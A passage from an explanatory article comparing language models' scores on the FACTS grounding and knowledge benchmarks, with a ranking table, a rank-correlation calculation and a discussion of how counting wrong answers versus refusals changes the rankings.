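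Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response against the reference as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for cases it can't decide. These grades don't exactly match either formula above. They depend on whether the response gives the right answer, so a true extra detail shouldn't lower the grade, and a false one could go unnoticed.

Google's models may have had a slight advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the answers using web search, although people then verified them. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of Gemini, OpenAI and xAI models gave the same ranking as Gemini alone, which makes bias in the grading less likely but doesn't rule out bias in the choice of questions.

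### Do the rankings agree?

All 15 models took both tests, so their rankings can be compared directly. The last column shows the share of knowledge questions that a model attempted but didn't get right. It is calculated from the published rates and may include a few answers that the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Grounding | Knowledge: right | Knowledge: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.2% (2nd) | 34.9% |
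| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% (3rd) | 55.8% (5th) | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) | 22.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% (5th) | 30.6% (10th) | 55.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% (6th) | 29.0% (11th) | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% (7th) | 16.0% (14th) | 16.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% (8th) | 20.4% (13th) | 34.6% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% (9th) | 33.2% (8th) | 36.9% |
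| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10th) | 58.6% (3rd) | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% (11th) | 43.2% (7th) | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% (12th) | 51.5% (6th) | 44.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% (13th) | 15.8% (15th) | 69.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 41.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% (15th) | 20.5% (12th) | 69.1% |

The rankings agree only weakly. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is

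ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × 224) = 0.28.

With 15 models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were in the top five on both tests, but o3 was fourth on knowledge and second to last on grounding.

A combined score can hide such differences. Across all four FACTS tests, o3 averaged 52.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 51.3. Their scores were also nearly the same for images and for answering with web search, but Claude was 26 points ahead on grounding and o3 was 26 points ahead on knowledge. Claude is probably the better choice for summarising contracts, and o3 for answering questions from memory.

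The agreement may be weak because a model with more knowledge has more true details to add, and the grounding test penalises them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on knowledge and 5 points lower on grounding, which fits this explanation. But Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the unsupported claims were true, so the models may instead have misread the documents or made things up.

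Different models also led the two tests in March 2026. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric with 78.93%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are more useful for comparing the tests than for choosing a model.

### Counting wrong answers

A knowledge test can also rank models by how rarely they give a wrong answer, which is closer to what most people mean by hallucination. GPT-5 mini was the best of the 15 models by this measure, although it came second to last for right answers. It declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and got 16.4% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Opus declined 14.0% and got 55.5% wrong.

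This ranking of the models agrees somewhat better with their ranking on the grounding test, with a correlation of 0.43. That would make sense if some models are generally more cautious, both about answering from memory and about going beyond a document. The sample is still too small to be sure.

A test that counts only wrong answers gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question, while one that counts only right answers rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses both counts in AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions in six domains. The benchmark's index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts refusals as zero.

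Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led this index with 33 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 14, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the most correct answers. Since the newer Gemini model scored 17 points higher without answering more questions correctly, the share of all questions it answered incorrectly must have been at least 17 percentage points lower.
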